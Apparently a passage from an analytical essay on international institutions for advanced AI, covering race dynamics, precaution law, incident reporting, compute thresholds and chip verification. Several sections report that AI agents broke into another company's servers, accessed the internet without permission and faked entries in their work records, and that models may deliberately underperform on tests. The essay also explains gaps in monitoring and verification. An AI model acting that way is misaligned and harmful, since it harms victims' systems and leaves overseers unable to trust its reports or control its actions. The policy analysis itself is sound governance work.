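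*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds that national rules may fail even inside the country that adopts them, because its residents can use foreign systems and foreign accidents and attacks can reach them. The July attack supports the premise that harm can easily cross borders. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers over the internet, and a national border between the two companies would not have stopped them.

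Domestic law might still be enough. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that companies neglect safety when other people bear the cost, and stop doing so once regulation makes them bear it themselves, as in mining, meatpacking and steamboats. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo became the leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. If American courts made American developers pay for all the damage they caused, people in other countries would also be safer, even without an international body.

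In the example above, a company liable for the full $36 million would buy the safeguard. But liability works only if foreign victims can identify who harmed them and sue, and the defendant can pay. When Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. A company also can't pay damages many times larger than its value, and nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction. Liability therefore works well for moderate harm with a known cause, but poorly for the worst cases.

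Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that accidents mostly hurt the country where they happen, which gives each government its own reason to prevent them. They compare AI to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never led to an arms race. But fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident spread across much of Europe, and within months states agreed on a convention requiring them to warn one another of such accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis and treat cyberattacks separately, as misuse. The July attack doesn't fit this division well, because it was an accident from OpenAI's point of view and a cyberattack from Hugging Face's.

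### Two versions of the race

Ho and colleagues expect competition to discourage states from regulating AI, since each may fear falling behind the others. Whether an international body can help depends on what the states stand to gain. The tables below show two possible sets of payoffs for states A and B, each of which can restrain its developers or race. The first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's.

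| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 3 points by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 point by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is worth one point more in either case, and the same is true for B. Both states therefore race and get 2 points each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because a state that believes the other's promise gains by breaking its own. The states need enforcement, with an expected penalty of more than one point for racing. If inspectors catch only half of all secret races, the penalty for a state that is caught has to exceed two points.

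States that face this choice every year could enforce restraint themselves by threatening to race forever if another state races. With these payoffs, the threat works if each state values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. But it fails if a single successful race would settle the contest permanently.

In the second table, a lone racer does worse than it would if both states restrained:

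| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by restraining if B restrains, and by racing if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. If *p* is the probability that B restrains, A expects 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from restraining and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Restraining is the better choice when *p* is above ½. Each state needs only assurance that the other will restrain, so an international body could help just by showing each state what the other is doing.

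Researchers disagree about which game describes AI development. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for AI models, treats races to build more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argue that a race to build the most advanced AI is a trust dilemma, because racing endangers the racer too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

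The danger of losing control can turn the first game into the second. Suppose that any race, by one state or both, has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. In the first table, the lone racer's expected payoff falls from 4 to 2.8, the other state's from 1 to 0.7, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1.4. If both hold back, each still gets 3, which is more than a lone racer can now expect. This is true whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 25%. But even at 30%, a state should hold back only if it is at least 78% sure that the other will.

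*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a different game, in which two unsafe players earn more in each round than two safe ones. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 points each. Two unsafe players expect 68 × (1 − *p*) points each, where *p* is the chance that a player loses everything to accumulated risk. The unsafe players do worse only if *p* exceeds about 13%. Below that, neither player would gain from an agreement to play safe.

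The case for cooperation therefore depends on an estimate of risk that nobody can check against past cases. States with different estimates also face different incentives. If state A puts the chance of disaster at 10%, it sees a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever state B does. B may put the chance at 30% and prefer to hold back if A does too, but if it expects A to race, it does better by racing as well. One government that doubts the risk is enough to start a race, so a scientific assessment that both governments trust may matter as much as inspections.

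Narayanan and Kapoor find no sign that governments are rushing carelessly to use AI, and they see American rhetoric about China as focused on building models. American state legislatures introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024, so competition does not appear to have ended regulation. But their argument assumes that the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. The July attack is evidence against this, because most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model.

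A more serious problem is that enforcement may be least effective when states need it most. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that no realistic commitment can change the payoffs when states believe their survival is at stake. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) finds that cooperation was a major challenge in simulated AI races. The best chances of a good outcome came from recognising the danger early, building trust over years, and eventually making agreements with robust verification. An international body is therefore more promising in the second game, where it mainly has to provide information, than in the first, where it would have to punish powerful states.

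### Does international law already require precaution?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They regard it as a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment. They combine it with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create. They conclude that states must regulate AI because many experts think it may pose such a threat.

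Their sources differ a lot in how far they bind states:

| Legal source | What it contributes | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | The best-known wording of the principle | A declaration, not a treaty |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | The right to life | Binding on states that have joined |
| General Comment 36 (2019) | Duty to act on reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies | Influential interpretation by the UN Human Rights Committee |
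| Law of the Sea tribunal, seabed opinion (2011) | Ignoring plausible signs of risk breaches the duty of care | Advisory |
| Law of the Sea tribunal, MOX Plant order (2001) | "Prudence and caution" require states to share information about risks | Binding on Ireland and the United Kingdom |
| European Court of Human Rights, *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) | Duty to assess industrial risks and inform the public | Binding on Romania |
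| Inter-American Court of Human Rights opinion (2017) | Precaution as part of the right to life | Advisory |

The right to life is the strongest part of the argument. In cases about dangerous activities, the European Court has required states to regulate licensing, operation, security and supervision before anyone is hurt. The Human Rights Committee has considered threats to life from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away. Human rights law doesn't bind AI companies directly, but it can oblige a state to regulate them. China has signed the Covenant without ratifying it, but Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

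Extending precaution to AI is harder, because most of these authorities concern the environment or public health. Druzin and colleagues cite several sources that weaken their own case. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary rule. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, declined to treat it as reversing the burden of proof. The legal scholar James Crawford wrote that the principle may only justify regulation, not require it. On that reading, a state could use precaution to defend AI restrictions against a trade complaint, but it would break no rule by doing nothing.

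The ICJ's July 2025 opinion on climate change partly supports the argument. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the court treated precaution as an integral part of the care states must take to prevent significant environmental harm. It also held that the required care increases with the probability and seriousness of the harm. UNRIC's *Climate*, a UN summary, reports that the duties to prevent harm and to cooperate bind all states under customary law. Mayer's *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation* (2026) also describes a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system.

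The court's opinion concerns the environment. A court could extend its reasoning to AI by analogy, but the opinion doesn't do so. The United Nations text of the opinion lists the duties to prevent environmental harm and to cooperate under customary law, but puts precaution in a separate section on "other principles". The court's sliding scale is difficult to apply to extinction, because the harm is as serious as it could be but nobody knows the probability.

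The evidence is stronger for some AI risks than for others. The seabed opinion requires states to respond to "plausible indications" of risk. Since July, governments have had evidence well beyond that standard for the risk of AI agents breaking into other people's computers, whereas the argument that AI could cause human extinction still depends on extrapolation and theory. A legal duty to prevent serious security incidents therefore has a firmer basis than a duty to prevent extinction, although Druzin and colleagues focus on extinction.

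Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish that states must create a global regulator. Human rights courts let states choose how to protect life, so a strict national licensing law might be enough. The international part of the argument rests on the duty to cooperate, and the MOX Plant order supports sharing information much more clearly than it supports giving a new body power over companies.

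Druzin and colleagues also find it logical to keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their possible harms. No developer can currently meet that standard for a general-purpose agent, so it would amount to a ban on such agents.

### Precaution against precaution

Delaying an AI system can also lead to deaths. If a system would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 people a year, holding it back for two years would result in 200,000 deaths that the treatment could have prevented. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has encouraged states to use AI to protect the right to life, so that right can support both deploying AI and delaying it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle because they can forbid both regulation and inaction, since each can cause harm. John McGinnis, another legal scholar, argues that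 the benefits of AI are certain while the existential risk is not, so regulators should wait to act until they know more.

Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In those cases he supports a large margin of safety at the lowest cost. This makes inexpensive measures, such as better containment during tests, easier to defend than a long halt to development. A society can usually recover from a delayed treatment but not from extinction, which is a good reason to give extinction extra weight. A decision to halt development should still take into account the patients who would die during the delay.

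Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. On this view, governments should fund research and require disclosure before they restrict anything. The comparison is less reassuring when evidence arrives slowly, because astronomers had years to measure the asteroid, while one generation of AI models may replace another before researchers have understood the first.

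### Who sees the pattern?

Serious failures may be too rare for any one company to recognise a pattern. Suppose ten companies each have a certain kind of failure at random, on average three times in ten years, and that people need to see two cases before they suspect a common cause. In a given year, each company has about a 4% chance of seeing at least two cases, while someone who receives reports from all ten has an 80% chance.

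After the July attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. Until then, outsiders couldn't know that the problem extended beyond OpenAI. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had disclosed the exact date of the attack by 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Other developers needed such details to check their own systems.

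It is less clear that this sharing has to be global. American companies could report to an American agency, which would probably act faster than a body that needs agreement among many governments. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, so two good national systems would cover most developers. Attackers could also learn from shared details of security holes, and companies may fear lawsuits or embarrassment.

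A global body would be useful for comparing confirmed cases over months, especially when a developer in one country causes harm in another or when rival governments won't share information directly. It is poorly suited to an emergency that lasts a few hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also support mandatory incident reporting, because it helps whether or not AI turns out to be especially dangerous. They point out that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it misses incidents that never make the news.

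### Countries that can't assess the risks they bear

Most governments can't test a model themselves, so they have to trust the company that sells it or another government that has tested it. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Decisions in two countries can therefore expose people everywhere to risks they had no say in. If people should have a say in serious risks that others impose on them, countries that can't test models have a claim to independent information and a part in setting the rules.

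But a vote doesn't give a government the expertise to judge a model, and the states that have the models may ignore the result. Some countries might gain more by testing models jointly with their neighbours or setting conditions for sale in their own markets. Small markets have less leverage because a company can afford to leave them, and none of these measures stops an AI agent based abroad from attacking a local hospital.

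Central control could also worsen the imbalance. The United States and China would probably dominate any agency that decided who may build advanced AI, and its licences could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting AI to a few developers creates single points of failure, because a flaw in one widely used model can affect every product built on it. They compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

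The argument from representation therefore supports shared testing and a voice in decisions more strongly than it supports a central licensing body. It can conflict with the argument from competition, because poorer countries can inspect open models and adapt them to their own languages, while states that want to prevent a race may want to restrict those models.

### Resilience instead of restriction

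Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better at withstanding harm, which they call resilience, than limit who can build AI. Resilience includes finding and fixing software flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and helping hospitals and schools defend their computers. Their May 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that a regime like the one for nuclear weapons would have serious drawbacks and work less well for AI. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that publicly available models lag behind the best ones by a few months at most.

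They also use a historical example to show the drawbacks of restriction. The American government once limited exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. The government later lifted most of those limits, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

The July attack partly supports the case for resilience. Hugging Face detected the intruders itself and investigated with help from an openly available model. Better defences also work against attacks that nobody predicted, which matters when people can't foresee what a more capable system will do. But Hugging Face still lost private data, and resilience can't address damage from which society can't recover. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release could give defenders a few months' head start. That could also be valuable if defenders use the time to fix their systems.

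One of their objections doesn't fit loss of control well. They set a high bar for restricting companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as developers whose customers misuse a model. But in July, OpenAI was running the agents itself, and a rule about how a company contains its own experiments restricts the party that creates the danger.

The follow-up is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI justifies extraordinary rules because it gains dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, and expect drastic restrictions to look more attractive if this continues. They support international cooperation, so they mainly disagree with supporters of a global body about whether that body should restrict who can build and release AI.

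### Impossible or unsolved?

None of these arguments requires proof that full control is impossible. Shared safety rules make sense if today's systems fail too often, given the damage a failure could do abroad. An agreement to restrain a race requires governments to believe that racing is dangerous enough to justify restraint, and precaution is by definition a response to uncertainty.

Sharing incident reports is useful only if control is partly achievable, because people can learn from past failures only when those failures have something in common with future ones. The case for representation hardly depends on the limits of control. If one country could control a superintelligence perfectly, the others would have even more reason to want a say in how it was used.

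Present uncertainty is also enough to justify a temporary halt to the most dangerous work, if the expected reduction in risk is worth the delay. Governments would have to decide what evidence would be enough to end the halt. That is difficult while nobody can measure very low failure rates, but the decision would at least give developers a standard to work towards.

A permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to justify. Its supporters have to show either that no future method could make control adequate, or that any remaining chance of failure would be unacceptable. The impossibility results don't establish the first claim, because they leave low failure rates possible. They would strongly support a ban if the second claim were true, because only full control would then be acceptable. But whether to accept a very small chance of extinction in return for large benefits is a value judgement,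 and governments may reasonably disagree about it.

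## What could an international body do about systems that nobody can fully predict?

An international body could assess the evidence, set common rules, check that states follow them, and help states respond when something goes wrong. Most of these tasks don't depend on knowing what the next AI system will do. The main exception is limiting what companies may build, because states have to set the limit before anyone knows which systems will be dangerous.

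In 2023, Ho and colleagues divided the possible tasks among four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to advanced models, and an AI Safety Project would do technical research. Ho and colleagues don't list incident reporting or emergency communication among the functions. Later designs cover verification in much more detail.

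### Scientific assessment

The usual model for the Commission is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers. Scientists and government representatives go through key documents line by line, and any change must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. This makes it awkward for a government to dismiss the findings later.

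It also takes a long time. The IPCC completes a full set of reports about every seven years, and a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 4,000-fold in that time. The UN Scientific Panel is faster because it reports yearly without government approval, but governments are less committed to its findings. Ho and colleagues foresaw this trade-off and thought smaller, less formal panels might suit AI better.

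Access to evidence is a more important difference between AI and climate science. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, but AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models. Unlike the IPCC, an assessment body for AI would therefore need a right to examine companies' models and incident records.

A panel can assess advanced AI without a firm forecast. It can describe several possible rates of progress and state which results over the next year would favour one over another.

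### Incident reporting

The best model for incident reporting is probably the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Under its rules, the state where an aircraft crashes investigates, and the home states of its designer, manufacturer and operator can take part. Investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days. They aim to prevent another accident rather than assign blame, which makes it easier for pilots and airlines to admit mistakes.

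An AI company could report incidents to its national authority within a fixed time, and the authority could remove trade secrets and details of security holes before passing the reports on. The duty to report could depend on an observable fact, such as an agent gaining access that no person had authorised, so nobody would have to predict the incident or understand its cause first. Such a rule would have covered the forbidden internet access that OpenAI staff had noticed by late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

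AI incidents are in some ways harder to investigate than plane crashes. A plane crash is hard to miss, whereas OpenAI learned of its agents' attack only after contacting the victim. Some of the July agents also faked entries in the records of their work, which a flight recorder can't do. And while a plane crashes in one place, an agent can run in one country, break into servers in another and harm customers in a third. The developer's home state should probably lead the investigation, because it can demand the company's records, and the affected states should have a right to join.

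### Common standards and outside audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards, leaves national authorities to apply them and certify aircraft, and audits those authorities. States can refuse flights from countries that fall short, which gives those countries a strong reason to comply. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could likewise restrict imports of AI from countries that a new international AI organisation hasn't certified. They also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Many non-member states follow its rules because they consider it in their interest.

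Some useful standards for AI don't depend on predicting how a system will behave. A standard could require a separate login for every agent, a way for agents to alert a person, and regular drills in which staff stop all running agents within a set time. An auditor could check all of these now. By contrast, an auditor would need millions of realistic trials to check whether a system meets a very low maximum failure rate.

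Aircraft engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear and add a margin of safety. Nobody can do the same for a neural network, so an AI standard can't simply copy an airworthiness certificate. Border controls are also weaker for AI, because a plane has to land somewhere, while people can download a model's weights or use a foreign service over the internet.

Setting standards among many states is also slow. Ho and colleagues note that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. They suggest that a small group of leading states could deal with urgent risks first, though countries that did not help write the rules may be less willing to adopt them.

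Auditors need better access than they usually get. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that developers generally let outside evaluators put questions to a model but not inspect its weights, training data or algorithms. Companies fear leaks, which secure-computing features on recent Nvidia chips could address. The auditor and the company both inspect the testing code, the code runs on the company's private data inside a protected part of the chip, and only the result comes out. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this with private data from more than one organisation.

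Harack thinks companies and public institutes could use the method at scale today for commercial models. He wouldn't rely on it to protect state secrets, because its designers didn't build it to withstand the United States or China. The method also shows only that a test ran correctly, and a model that recognises tests can still recognise one that runs on a secure chip.

### Thresholds in computing power

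Regulators need a way to decide which models a rule covers. Many proposals count the arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, which are roughly

6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights, also called parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to change the weights. A model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes

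6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

That is just above the threshold of 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a systemic risk, and it gives the model's developer extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks and reporting serious incidents.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, without knowing how the model will behave. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, the computation needed to match the model in the example would fall below the EU's line after two months, to 4 × 10^24 operations after one year, and to about 1.3 × 10^24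 after two years.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2. A reduction that large would take almost two years at the average rate of progress.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the amount of computation behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of new models, while missing smaller models that are becoming more capable. Some researchers have recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26. A single threshold cannot both cover only the frontier and catch a particular dangerous ability, because regulators would have to keep raising it for the first purpose and lowering it for the second.

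Ansari lists several other ways to stay under a limit. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, fine-tune or enlarge an existing model, or let a model do more computation when it answers. The EU also relies on figures that companies report, with no independent technical check.

Proposals to ban large training runs set the limit anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If efficiency triples each year, that thousandfold range represents more than six years of progress. Choosing a limit requires a forecast of which scale will be dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows this scale and choose 10^24 to be cautious. Their limit would prohibit training new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models with public weights that each took about four or five times that many operations. People could still use existing models of that size.

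### Thresholds in tested ability

A rule could instead apply to any model that passes a certain test, such as completing an attack on a simulated company network without help. Gains in efficiency wouldn't weaken this rule, because it would cover any model that passed the test, whatever its size. It also wouldn't apply to a large model that turned out to be harmless.

Ability tests can also miss an ability because the model deliberately underperforms, a user later gives it tools that the testers didn't have, or the testers never thought to look for it. The tests also come late, because the model has to exist first. A rule that took effect only at release would not have applied to the unreleased model behind most of the July attack. Scher and colleagues want to prevent training for a similar reason, which is that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who can run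 it.

The two kinds of threshold work better together. A low computing threshold could determine which models need testing, and the test results could determine which safeguards those models need. Doctors do something similar when they screen many people with a cheap test and give a more accurate one to those who test positive.

Regulators would still have to forecast efficiency, but only until they next review the testing threshold. If they review it every two years, they should set it at one-ninth of the scale that worries them today, and lower still to allow for a jump in efficiency. If they are too cautious, some harmless models will go through unnecessary tests, but that would do much less harm than banning them.

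### Red lines

A red line prohibits something outright instead of setting conditions for it. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of leading scientists, issued a consensus statement on red lines in March 2024, according to Druzin and colleagues.

States can obey some red lines much more easily than others. If they agree never to let an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, each government can comply by leaving that decision to its officers. A ban on AI systems copying themselves to other computers without permission is harder to obey, because a developer can try to prevent the copying but can't promise that it will never happen. The ban would therefore need to specify what evidence of safety a developer must have before running a system, which again requires tests and standards.

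*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrows principles from the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the closest model for a red line, since it bans a whole class of weapons and sends inspectors to verify compliance. A chemist can identify a nerve agent from a sample without relying on the owner's word, but nobody can yet tell from a model's weights whether the model will copy itself.

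### Finding the chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear technology to military use, as Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count it and monitor it with seals and cameras. Specialised chips are the closest equivalent in AI to enriched uranium. Advanced chips are expensive and easy to count, and few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

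The comparison has serious limits. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and that amount stays the same, while the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability shrinks from year to year. A thief can also copy a model's weights, which is impossible with uranium. The five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises accept IAEA inspections only at sites they choose to offer, but an AI agency would be of little use unless it could inspect the United States and China.

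Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into tracking new chips, watching the chips in known facilities, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds fall. Suppose each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about half the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip in a fast, low-precision mode. Hidden facilities of different sizes would then break a limit in these times:

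| Hidden chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 1.2 × 10^25 | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 2 weeks | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4½ months | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 4 months | Almost 4 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

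Satellites can reliably find only facilities around the largest of these sizes. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four below it. Yet an operator could exceed a limit of 10^24 operations within four months using only 100 of those chips. Either the limit has to be much higher, or inspectors need better ways to find small sites.

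Sales records help a little. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They can't rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner actively hides it.

These estimates come from public research, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical obstacles, but commercial secrecy and national sovereignty may stop inspectors well before cooling towers become too small to see.

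### What inspectors could verify in a known data centre

Inspectors in a data centre can count the chips but can't see what they are computing. A company could train a new model while declaring that it is using the chips to answer customers' questions.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check this without exposing the company's secrets. A device attached to the data centre's network computes a short code, or fingerprint, from the data that passes through, and stores only the code. Later, the company brings the original data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. A computer there recalculates the fingerprints. If they match, the data is genuine, and the computer runs the agreed tests on it and releases only the verdict.

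This requires new equipment, but not new AI chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install external devices in as little as several months, though they list unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty at scale. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes such a device, but only as a schematic design.

New security features inside the chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. By then, if efficiency triples each year, developers would need between 400 and 6,500 times less computation for the same ability. Any agreement made soon would therefore have to rely on external devices, inspectors and the features that chips already have.

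What inspectors can check depends on the claim:

| Claim to check | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A large data centre is where its owner says it is | Satellite images, electricity records, visits | A reliable way to find small or hidden sites |
| An exported chip is in the permitted country | Trade records | Widespread use of location checks, which are close to ready |
| A company ran an agreed test on its real data | Secure-computing features on recent chips | Protection against attacks by a major power |
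| A particular model produced an answer | Fast cryptographic proofs, at the research stage | Equally practical proofs for training |
| A data centre did only permitted training | Partial evidence from inspectors and staff | Proven network devices and a neutral data centre |

In the location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, even if its owner tries to disguise its position. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents the proofs for answers. Its method cuts the time they take from minutes to milliseconds but doesn't cover training.

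*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, because every method has gaps. One uses security features in the chips. Two use external devices, one to intercept data between chips and the other to measure things like power consumption. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

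If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation and all six were independent, together they would catch 98% of violations. But a small, loyal team could defeat all three layers that depend on people at once. If those three succeed or fail together, the figure falls only to 94%. Both figures rest on the invented 50%, however, and nobody has tested the technical layers against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect states to find ways around those layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so states could start with them.

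Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then, because armies won't let rivals inspect them closely. Their estimate for data centres allows for rapid gains in efficiency and for training spread over many sites, which makes it more credible. It also relies on a political forecast that governments will want verification to work.

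### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty that combines many of these tools. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above 10^24 operations and monitors training above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent together outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations.

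An operator might get around this by connecting many small groups of chips over the internet. Ten groups of 16 chips would need only about ten weeks if the connection didn't slow them down. In practice it would slow them somewhat, but Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights using chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections.

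The treaty would also restrict research. If developers kept getting more from each chip, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models, and Scher and colleagues don't think governments should monitor those computers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, so officials could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

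The restrictions on research are the most doubtful part of the plan. An idea is easier to hide than a data centre, and a researcher can make progress on paper or with a few permitted chips. The restrictions would also give governments new powers to watch scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think that letting a handful of people control a superintelligence would be a greater danger to freedom.

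The treaty does not require predicting when superintelligence will arrive, because the ban would apply as soon as the treaty took effect and could last for decades. States might lift it once researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked. But the plan still depends on forecasts that models below the treaty's threshold will stay safe and that the research restrictions will hold. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but acknowledge that governments lacked the will to adopt it. They therefore suggest starting with transparency and trust-building measures, which would be worth having even if the full treaty never followed.

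### Joint safety research and shared access

Ho and colleagues model their AI Safety Project on CERN, the European physics laboratory, where many countries share equipment that few could afford alone. Governments would supply computing power and engineers, and AI companies would agree to give the project access to their models. The project wouldn't need to forecast progress accurately, although its researchers would have to guess which problems the next systems will have.

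CERN's physicists publish their results openly, and a stolen particle measurement would have little commercial value. An advanced AI model is worth billions of dollars and may be dangerous in the wrong hands, so companies may refuse to share its weights. Researchers can develop many tests by questioning a model, but they need its weights to study how it works inside. Ho and colleagues also worry that the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies where new models appear first, and suggest that some people could hold posts at both the project and a company.

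The proposed Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build AI systems for countries that can't afford their own. One precedent is the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of uranium for power stations that lose their normal supply. A government could offer membership as a reward for accepting safety rules. The comparison is limited because the bank's uranium isn't enriched enough for a bomb, whereas the same general-purpose model may help one user write medical software and another attack a hospital. Giving countries access to a model through secure servers is safer than handing over its weights, because the operator can withdraw access.

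Harack and colleagues think that agreements to pool resources can already be verified, because members can see what a shared institution does with their money and equipment. Joint research could therefore begin well before states can check one another's data centres.

### Emergency communication

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how slowly their leaders' messages travelled. A similar link for AI could help a government explain that an attack came from a runaway test and wasn't an act of war. It would be most useful if officials agreed on contacts and message formats in advance and practised using them. An international body could keep the list of contacts and run the exercises, while governments spoke to each other directly.

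A useful message would identify the systems involved, where they were running and how to block them. In July, for example, a list of the stolen credentials would have let Hugging Face cancel them at once.

Direct lines between states could fail if a government doesn't report an accident promptly. In 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Other countries can't detect an escaped AI agent this way, and its victims may not know who it belongs to. A government also can't warn anyone if the company hasn't told it, so direct lines between states depend on companies reporting quickly to their own governments.

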